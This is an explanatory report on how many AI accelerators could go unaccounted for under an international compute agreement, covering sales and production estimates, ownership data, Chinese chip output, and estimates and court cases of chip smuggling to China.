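# How Many AI Chips Could Go Unaccounted For Under an International Compute Agreement

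## What it means for an AI chip to be unaccounted for

An international compute agreement would be a treaty under which governments limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking the computer chips it runs on. No such treaty exists, but researchers have written proposals and draft texts. One of these, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would consolidate the chips and give inventory data to international inspectors. Inspectors under any such agreement will miss some chips. Whether the missing chips are enough to defeat the agreement depends on how many there are, what they could do together, and what the inspectors count as missing.

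An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models, which requires doing enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on AI hardware.

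A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A training run is the process that turns data into a finished model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI used around 100,000 H100 chips to train the previous version, Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

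### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts every model into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies that ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100, is slower, so 400 of them count as about 126 H100e.

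The H100e is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The H100e is still the most practical unit available for adding up a world total, but it does not measure what a given set of chips can do in every kind of work.

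The installed base is all the AI chips that exist and are usable at a given date, counted in H100e. At the end of 2025 it was roughly 20 million H100e, the Epoch AI total that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses for comparison. (Coincidentally, the number of physical chips sold by then was also about 20 million.) The H100e total covers all chips sold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to service. An agreement would also have to count chips that have been sold but not yet installed, since they could still be sent elsewhere.

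The definition of an AI chip is a matter of choice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* sets a threshold just below the A100, based on a chip's total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) and that performance per unit of chip area. US export controls use similar tests. A gaming card below the threshold does not count as unaccounted for, whatever its owner does with it. If people learned to pool such cards for serious training, the agreement would have a gap that an audit of AI chips would not detect.

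### Why chips and not buildings

Training frontier models takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more, and very few firms can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, most of them in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of relevant fabrication plants at fewer than 20. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An inspector could therefore account for most of that capacity from five companies' records, but the remaining 29% is nearly 6 million H100e.

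Scher and Thiergart argue that looking for data centres instead would fail against a determined government, even though data centres are large, hot and visible from orbit. Their main reason is that one training run can be spread over several sites, which is called distributed training. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites with 5,000 each, and a state bent on cheating could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Such a site would be hard to pick out, because around 500 data centres in the world already had more than 10 megawatts when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and each new generation of chips needs less power for the same work.

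They add that a search for buildings would include many sites with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks that no state would willingly open. In 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power use. That share has presumably risen because AI capacity has grown so fast, but inspecting sensitive sites is still politically difficult. Finally, they argue that the supply chain is narrow, since chips, unlike buildings, pass through a few known factories before they are distributed.

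Satellites can still help, and Scher and Thiergart recommend watching construction as well, but they would rely mainly on chip tracking. They write that a state can probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with," and chip tracking is meant to ensure that it doesn't have them.

### Five ways to go missing

A chip is unaccounted for when the verifying body cannot tie it to a known owner and a verified location. This can happen in quite different ways, and the number of unaccounted-for chips alone does not show which ones occurred.

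Smuggling gets the most attention. A smuggled chip has entered a country in breach of export controls, chiefly the US restrictions, in place since 2022, on sales of advanced chips to China. Cases continue to surface. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested a California company owner on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

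A government can also leave lawfully acquired chips off its declaration. The government knows where these chips are, so they are unaccounted for only to outsiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding them as a separate task from checking what declared data centres are doing. Inspectors must establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. According to the draft agreement on superintelligence, even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. If so, sales records would show more chips entering a country than its government admits to.

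Sales records can't reveal chips made in an undisclosed factory. Those chips are missing from both the world total and the list of known locations, so the two counts can match exactly while the hidden stock grows. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods work only if secret production is infeasible. The evidence that it is infeasible is indirect. Huawei, which has to use a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to a forecast listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. A production line that also had to stay secret would presumably produce less.

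Bookkeeping errors can also make chips seem to be missing, even if nobody has hidden any. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its data on who owns the world's chips after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's twice, which had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. Inspectors relying on those figures would have searched for around 1 million H100e that didn't exist. Records can also fail to identify the owners of real chips. Epoch AI, for example, has no definitive breakdown of the owners it groups under "Other".

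Finally, an owner may write a chip off as scrapped but keep running it or sell it. The register would then omit a working chip, which is the dangerous kind of error. It is harmless if the register still lists a chip that was destroyed. Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from its totals and thinks the effect is small because so much of the stock is new. Old chips also add little to totals measured in H100e, but they remain useful for years. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and other uses continue after that.

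In real cases, it is rarely clear why chips are unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 across its sites, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other roughly 50,000 might have gone to China or be in storage, or the two counts might cover different things. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them had been diverted when it estimated total smuggling.

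### Missing from whose books

A chip that is missing from American records may still be documented in China. If a dealer outside China legally buys an H100 that ends up in a Chinese university laboratory, American records of the chip end with the dealer, but the university may have an invoice for it and treat it as ordinary equipment. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, and they appear in official documents there. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records of purchases by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware described official investment documents, reviewed by Bloomberg, in which Chinese developers openly planned for 115,000 restricted chips.

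China could therefore declare the laboratory's H100, and once inspectors had visited it, a chip that had been missing for years would be accounted for. China might prefer not to, since a declaration would help the United States trace the supplier. To get such chips declared, an agreement would probably have to promise that nobody would be punished for owning them. Chips in the United States can also be accounted for by one country but not the other. An American company may have faultless records for a cluster in Texas, but China has to take the company's word until the joint inspectorate has checked the cluster.

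Estimates of smuggling supply much of the available evidence, but they count a different set of chips from those that would be unaccounted for under an agreement. They include smuggled chips that Beijing might declare, and leave out chips that a state bought lawfully or made itself and then hid. Chips that Chinese firms rent over the internet from data centres abroad are not unaccounted for if inspectors know where the machines are, though what the customers do with them is a separate problem.

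### Shares and amounts, stocks and flows

The unaccounted share is the capacity of the unaccounted chips divided by the installed base. It is convenient for judging how well a tracking system works, but much less useful for judging how dangerous the gap is, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the installed base. Nuclear inspectors have long used the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of building a bomb cannot be ruled out.

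With an installed base of 20 million H100e, 1% is 200,000. That is about the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1, which was the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. With a base of 200 million, 1% is 2 million, nearly three times the 700,000 H100e of the largest site known in mid-2026. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the world was on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, and the total in H100e would be higher because newer chips are faster. If the base grew from 20 million to 200 million H100e, a treaty limit fixed at 1% would allow ten times as much computing capacity to go unaccounted for. To keep the gap at 200,000 H100e, inspectors would have to reduce it to 0.1% of the base.

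A similar confusion arises between a stock, which is what exists at a given date, and a flow, which is what arrives over a period. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 159,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, for a cumulative total of roughly 660,000 (these are medians, which do not add up exactly). The 2025 figure alone leaves out more than a quarter of that total. An agreement that stopped all smuggling would bring the flow to zero but leave the stock unchanged. Those 660,000 H100e were about 3% of the installed base at the end of 2025. If the base grew to 200 million H100e, their share would fall to 0.3% even if inspectors found none of the smuggled chips.

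Growth in production also makes new leaks more serious than old ones. The capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them, equal to a tenth of all the AI chip capacity that existed nine months earlier. If a fixed fraction of production goes missing each year, most of the missing capacity will be in recent, fast chips, so even a thorough one-off census of old chips cannot make up for poor control of new ones as they leave the factory.

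### The amount that would matter

The evidence has to show whether the number of chips that could be missing is smaller than the number that would matter. Both numbers change over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. The number that would matter therefore shrinks if the worry is a model as capable as today's best, but it has been growing if the worry is a secret project that keeps up with the largest open ones, because the computation used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020.

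It also matters how many of the missing chips one actor could bring together. One government with 200,000 missing H100e could run an AI programme on them, whereas the same number scattered among thousands of careless owners would mainly be a problem for auditors. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses that need thousands of chips for several months, and small, unconnected losses may not make any such use possible.

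Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that governments will decide politically how large an undeclared run a treaty must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Technical evidence will limit their choices, but chip data cannot settle how sure inspectors must be. He cites as precedent the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a seismologist, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

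## Sales and production records: how well the world's total is known

An inspector could estimate how many chips are unaccounted for by subtracting those at checked sites from all the chips ever sold. This works only if the error in the starting total is smaller than the number of missing chips the inspector is trying to detect. Nobody publishes a direct count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the total at 20 million H100e, using company accounts, price reports and analysts' guesses.

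### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from its revenue. Epoch AI takes the revenue from data-centre computing products, removes the 1–5% that comes from software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get a number of chips, and converts that number into H100e.

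Sales of the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, can be estimated from revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products, including about $99 billion from hardware. The H20 brought in roughly 13% of the hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion. At an average price of $12,200, this comes to 1.06 million chips, close to the 1 million that analysts cited by Reuters estimated for 2024. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, so these chips equal about 160,000 H100e. But the price is uncertain. Epoch AI's range is $10,000 to $15,000, and the same revenue would mean 1.29 million chips at the lower price and 860,000 at the higher one.

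Epoch AI deals with this by repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from such ranges, then reporting the median and a 90% interval. It notes that most of the intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes an extra step because Google buys them from Broadcom, which reports only its total revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $12 billion of this in 2025. It then estimates a price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. Its estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

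Some of the errors cancel when these estimates are added together. Suppose the world's stock consisted of ten equal product lines, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, with independent errors. The total would be uncertain by about ±13%, or 2.6 million H100e. The real uncertainty could be smaller, because Nvidia dominates the total and is the best-documented company. It could also be larger, because a mistake that affects several products at once, such as a wrong assumption about server prices, does not cancel.

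Nvidia has provided one good test of such estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It undercounted Blackwells by 460,000, or 1.15 million H100e at about 2.5 H100e each, and overcounted Hoppers by 300,000 H100e. The net undercount was about 850,000 H100e, even though Nvidia is the company with the best public data.

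### The latest total and its growth

The stock of roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 was three times the stock a year earlier, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1, according to a summary of the finding, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

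That interval is too wide for projecting forward from an old total. One year of growth from 20 million H100e gives 54 million at the low end and 82 million at the high end. More recent data suggest growth at the low end or a little below it. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e and kept growing at that pace, the total at the end of 2026 would be close to 50 million. This is an extrapolation, so it is less certain than the 2025 figure.

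### Who owns the chips

The ownership data divide the same sales figures among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had estimated Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at 11%. If that share had stayed constant, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seemed wrong during a construction boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

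Estimating smaller owners' holdings requires other evidence. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI uses this and the power each chip needs to estimate that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips not yet installed. For xAI, it relies on the size of two sites in and around Memphis.

Epoch AI lists computing capacity it cannot assign to an owner as "Other". This category includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia capacity, and Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's total, so at least 3 million H100e have no named owner in the data. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of them. Nvidia also earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States champion but companies usually own. Some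 of those companies are probably the same smaller cloud companies.

Any mistake about the named owners also makes the residual wrong. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of around 1 million H100e, which arose because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other". The separate sales total did not contain this error, and the correction brought the total across owners into line with it.

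That single bookkeeping error, made in good faith, was 1.5 times the median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

An error of 5% in a total of 20 million H100e is 1 million H100e, equivalent to 400,000 Blackwell chips or ten clusters of the size xAI used to train Grok 3. To detect a gap of 660,000 H100e by subtraction, an inspector would need to know that total to within 3.3%. If the total is now 50 million, a 5% error is 2.5 million H100e, and detecting the same gap requires knowing the total to within 1.3%. The published intervals are all much wider than that.

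### Chinese production

The United States and its allies can read Nvidia's accounts, but Huawei does not publish comparable figures for its Ascend chips, the leading Chinese make. Epoch AI therefore relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 805,000 chips, mostly the newer 910C model. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, with fewer 910Cs among them. Bloomberg reported around 300,000 of the 910C, and the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips of all models. The mix of models matters nearly as much as the number of chips, because a 910C is about twice as fast as the older 910B.

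| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e at Epoch AI's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | about 230,000, without 910Bs |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in all | (included) | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI's interval for that year, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, leaves out most of these alternatives. Epoch AI sides with SemiAnalysis because that firm's work is much more detailed. The Commerce Department may also have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. Until export controls tightened, Huawei had imported both the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them.

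Those imports make output hard to infer from the size of China's factories. Huawei may still be using dies and memory from earlier purchases, in which case its production can exceed what Chinese plants make. To estimate how many working dies China makes itself, an outsider needs to know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Raising the yield from 40% to 60% increases output by half from the same number of wafers. Every finished chip also needs memory, so if memory runs short, working dies will sit in storage. An outsider who saw only the die factory would then overestimate the number of usable chips, and could be surprised later if new memory supplies let Huawei finish the stored dies quickly.

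ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had made about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made around 700,000 of this. Epoch AI's sales count leaves out eight of the smaller makers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Together they had sold about a million chips, but these are so slow that they add only 160,000 H100e. Finding them would therefore matter much more to an agreement that counted physical chips than to one that counted computing capacity.

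Even company reports can contain unexplained discrepancies. Cambricon, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. The growth rates in the same report imply that in 2024 it sold about 38,900 chips but made only 25,000. Epoch AI attributes the extra 13,900 to small, cheap processors that are not used in data centres. Sales from older stock could produce the same gap. The amounts are tiny on a world scale, but an inspector reconciling production with sales would have to ask Cambricon which explanation is correct.

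### Retired chips and the choice of measure

Sales have grown so fast that leaving retired chips in the total can cause only a limited error. The stock at the end of 2024 was about a third of 20 million H100e, and new capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, so chips sold before 2024 amount to less than 2 million H100e. If all of them had been retired, the total would be about 9% too high. The actual error is probably far smaller, because Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

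The world total also depends on the unit of measurement. H100e measure arithmetic speed, which Nvidia reduced in the H20 to satisfy US rules. The H20 kept its high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference, the work of running a finished model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100 instead, China's legal purchases of foreign chips would rise from 460,000 H100e to more than 1.7 million, and the world total would rise by 6%.

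Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. For training runs, arithmetic speed is the more relevant measure, although a chip's stated specifications can mislead there too. ChinaTalk says the quality of Huawei's chips and software is an open question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives the same caution with its finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power.

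Negotiators could settle this uncertainty by agreement, unlike the uncertainty about how many Ascends Huawei made. They could attach to the treaty a list of chip models with an agreed rating for each. The ratings would no doubt be contentious, because a country with many H20s would want the H20 to have a low rating.

### Chips sold and chips located

Knowing that a company sold a chip is much easier than knowing where the chip went. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a catalogue of more than 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from public information from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. There were probably 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, so 1.6 to 3.2 million would be at identified sites. The other 13 or 14 million are known from chip sellers' accounts, but the catalogue does not give their locations.

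Epoch AI separately tracks the biggest data centres with satellite images and company statements, but these sites do not hold most of the chips. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100e, and the two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, called Project Rainier, had about 670,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 in September 2025. These five sites are among the best-known AI sites in the world, and together they account for about 7% of the capacity sold.

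Coverage is even poorer in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Researchers have been able to estimate the capacity of individual sites there. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate helps researchers judge how far China lags behind, but it gives the location of only a fraction of Huawei's Ascend chips.

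Estimating a site's size from outside is also imprecise. Epoch AI generally gives its data-centre estimates an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In early January 2026 it used such estimates to put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, starting from about a million at the two Rainier campuses and allowing for others elsewhere. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by 1.1 million chips, or more than 700,000 H100e, which again exceeds the median estimate for smuggling.

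A production-based forecast had come much closer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, based on the packaging capacity that the chip manufacturer TSMC had allotted to Amazon. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which would put the total for the two years at just under 1.4 million. This is only one case, but it supports the argument for counting chips near the factory.

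Customs records can show which country chips are in, but not which building. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ownership data lead to a similar share for China. Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Adding 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips brings China's share to about 9% of the world total. The two estimates cover different periods and their methods share some inputs, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

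Some chips have no site yet because nobody has installed them. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the capacity in operation at the end of 2025 was about 12 million H100e, not 16 million, and another 8 million were in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished halls. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate for two years of smuggling. Nvidia also held unsold or undelivered stock worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, which the sales total leaves out.

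### What manufacturers' records would settle

Much of this uncertainty exists only for outsiders. Nvidia knows its output without inferring it from revenue, and Amazon knew how many Trainium2 chips it had while others were guessing. An inspector with access to production ledgers, serial numbers and shipping records would not need to estimate prices, profit margins or product mix, and could presumably resolve the discrepancy of 460,000 Blackwells quickly.

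An inspector could also check a chip designer's records against those of its suppliers. Each chip contains parts from other firms, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) already estimates how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use. With the suppliers' actual records, an inspector could compare the memory delivered for a given chip model with the number of chips declared. A designer that left 100,000 chips out of its records would have to explain where the memory for them went, or persuade the memory maker to falsify its records as well.

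Shipping records are weaker on what happens to chips after the first delivery. Nvidia sells many chips to server manufacturers and distributors, who resell them. Around 20% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre part of those sales was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia, in its annual report, describes its revenue from indirect customers as an estimate based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. To trace a serial number beyond the first delivery, an inspector would need the books of the server makers, the distributors and the dozens of small cloud companies grouped under "Other". The inspector would lose track of any chip that one of these companies had resold without recording it or scrapped without proof.

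Chinese production would remain the other large uncertainty unless China opened its factories' records too. Chinese-made chips are less than 5% of the world's stock, and with full records from everyone else, an inspector would know almost exactly how many of the rest had left the factory. But the 90% range for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 H100e wide, and any uncounted chips within it would all belong to China.

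## Court cases, reporting and trade data: how many chips have been smuggled

Outsiders have tried harder to measure smuggling than any other way a chip can go missing. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which nearly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. The Commerce Department banned those too in October 2023, and Nvidia switched to the much slower H20. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand,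 Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

### Counting the sellers

In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), they put their median estimate for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, about eleven times as many, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

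Most of that estimate comes from multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China and verified 25. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 vendors and assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, which gives 117,000 chips a year, close to the published median.

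The volume per vendor matters far more than the number of vendors. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, vendors averaged only about 200 chips a year. With 75 vendors, that makes 15,000 chips, hardly more than the 2023 forecast. The other 100,000 or so depend on the assumption that some vendors sell far more than the average. The evidence for this is a few single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. These orders show that large vendors exist, but they are weak evidence about the typical vendor because, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledge, journalists are more likely to hear about large orders.

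They also modelled a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40–99% of them. They gave this route a 20% chance of having operated alongside the vendors in 2024. At the top of those ranges it would add nearly a million chips, which helps explain the distribution's long upper tail. They assigned a further 5% probability to their whole framework being wrong.

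As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies roughly 100,000 chips if every listing was typical and genuine. But stock figures were available on only one marketplace, some listings were probably fake, and one vendor can run several storefronts. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists. They also expect their model to understate how difficult smuggling is, because they concentrated on ways it could succeed.

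### ChinaTalk and the Supermicro case

ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. Adding the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024 brought the total to 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.345 million.

Before March 2026, the same simulation had given 240,000 H100e for 2025. That month, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that the defendants had diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers that contained Nvidia chips and were made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a large American manufacturer. This case alone raised ChinaTalk's median by 30%.

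The three defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must give prosecutors information on request, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

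Even this indictment is vague about how many chips reached China. It specifies $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025 and says that "most" of the servers the buyer ordered went to China, so the total value of those that did could be anywhere from about half of the $2.5 billion to nearly all of it.

ChinaTalk's total is also slightly too high, because it counts each chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Epoch AI converts their figure to 103,000 H100e, which would bring the total down to about 415,000. ChinaTalk calculated its range by adding the low ends for the two years together and the high ends together, which makes the range too wide unless the estimates for both years err in the same direction by the same degree.

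### Starting from the known cases

Epoch AI's higher median of 660,000 H100e, published in April 2026, has a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from two models, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and the other of chips being passed on to users inside China. The two should give about the same total, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

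The first model, based on diversion, starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these, and the gap in Megaspeed's inventory for another 111,000. The other ten cases come to about 28,000 H100e, and the smallest involves a college student with six A100s. The list excludes attempts known to have failed.

Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It reduces its estimate further to account for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it scales the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

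The total depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of diverted chips that investigators or journalists eventually discover. A simplified calculation adds three quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other figures, which gives about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy reduces this to 152,000, and dividing that by the detection rate gives the total.

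| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discounted column comes close to this, but it varies only the detection rate, whereas Epoch AI's model draws every input at random. In the model, a low detection rate can therefore be paired with Megaspeed diverting none of its chips or all of them. At a detection rate of 25%, the simplified total is about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China and 780,000 if all of them did.

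### How much goes undetected

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate: 10–80% with a median of 25% in the main text, and 10–60% with a median of 24.5% in a footnote. The difference has little effect on the median total, but in the simplified calculation, lowering the upper end from 80% to 60% raises the lowest total from 190,000 to 250,000 H100e. Readers can't tell from the published lower end of 180,000 which range the model used, because other inputs can also lower the result.

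The evidence for a detection rate of about 25% comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better guides than the rate for drug smuggling because chip diversion involves financial deception. It also distinguishes detection from interception, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can use the accounts to reconstruct years of earlier sales, including shipments that customs officers missed.

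The Supermicro case supports that argument, though it also shows how long detection can take. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China. At the usual eight chips per server, the check would have counted about 17,000 missing chips as present. The indictment came seven months later. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the case became public. Some chips that now count as undetected may already be under investigation.

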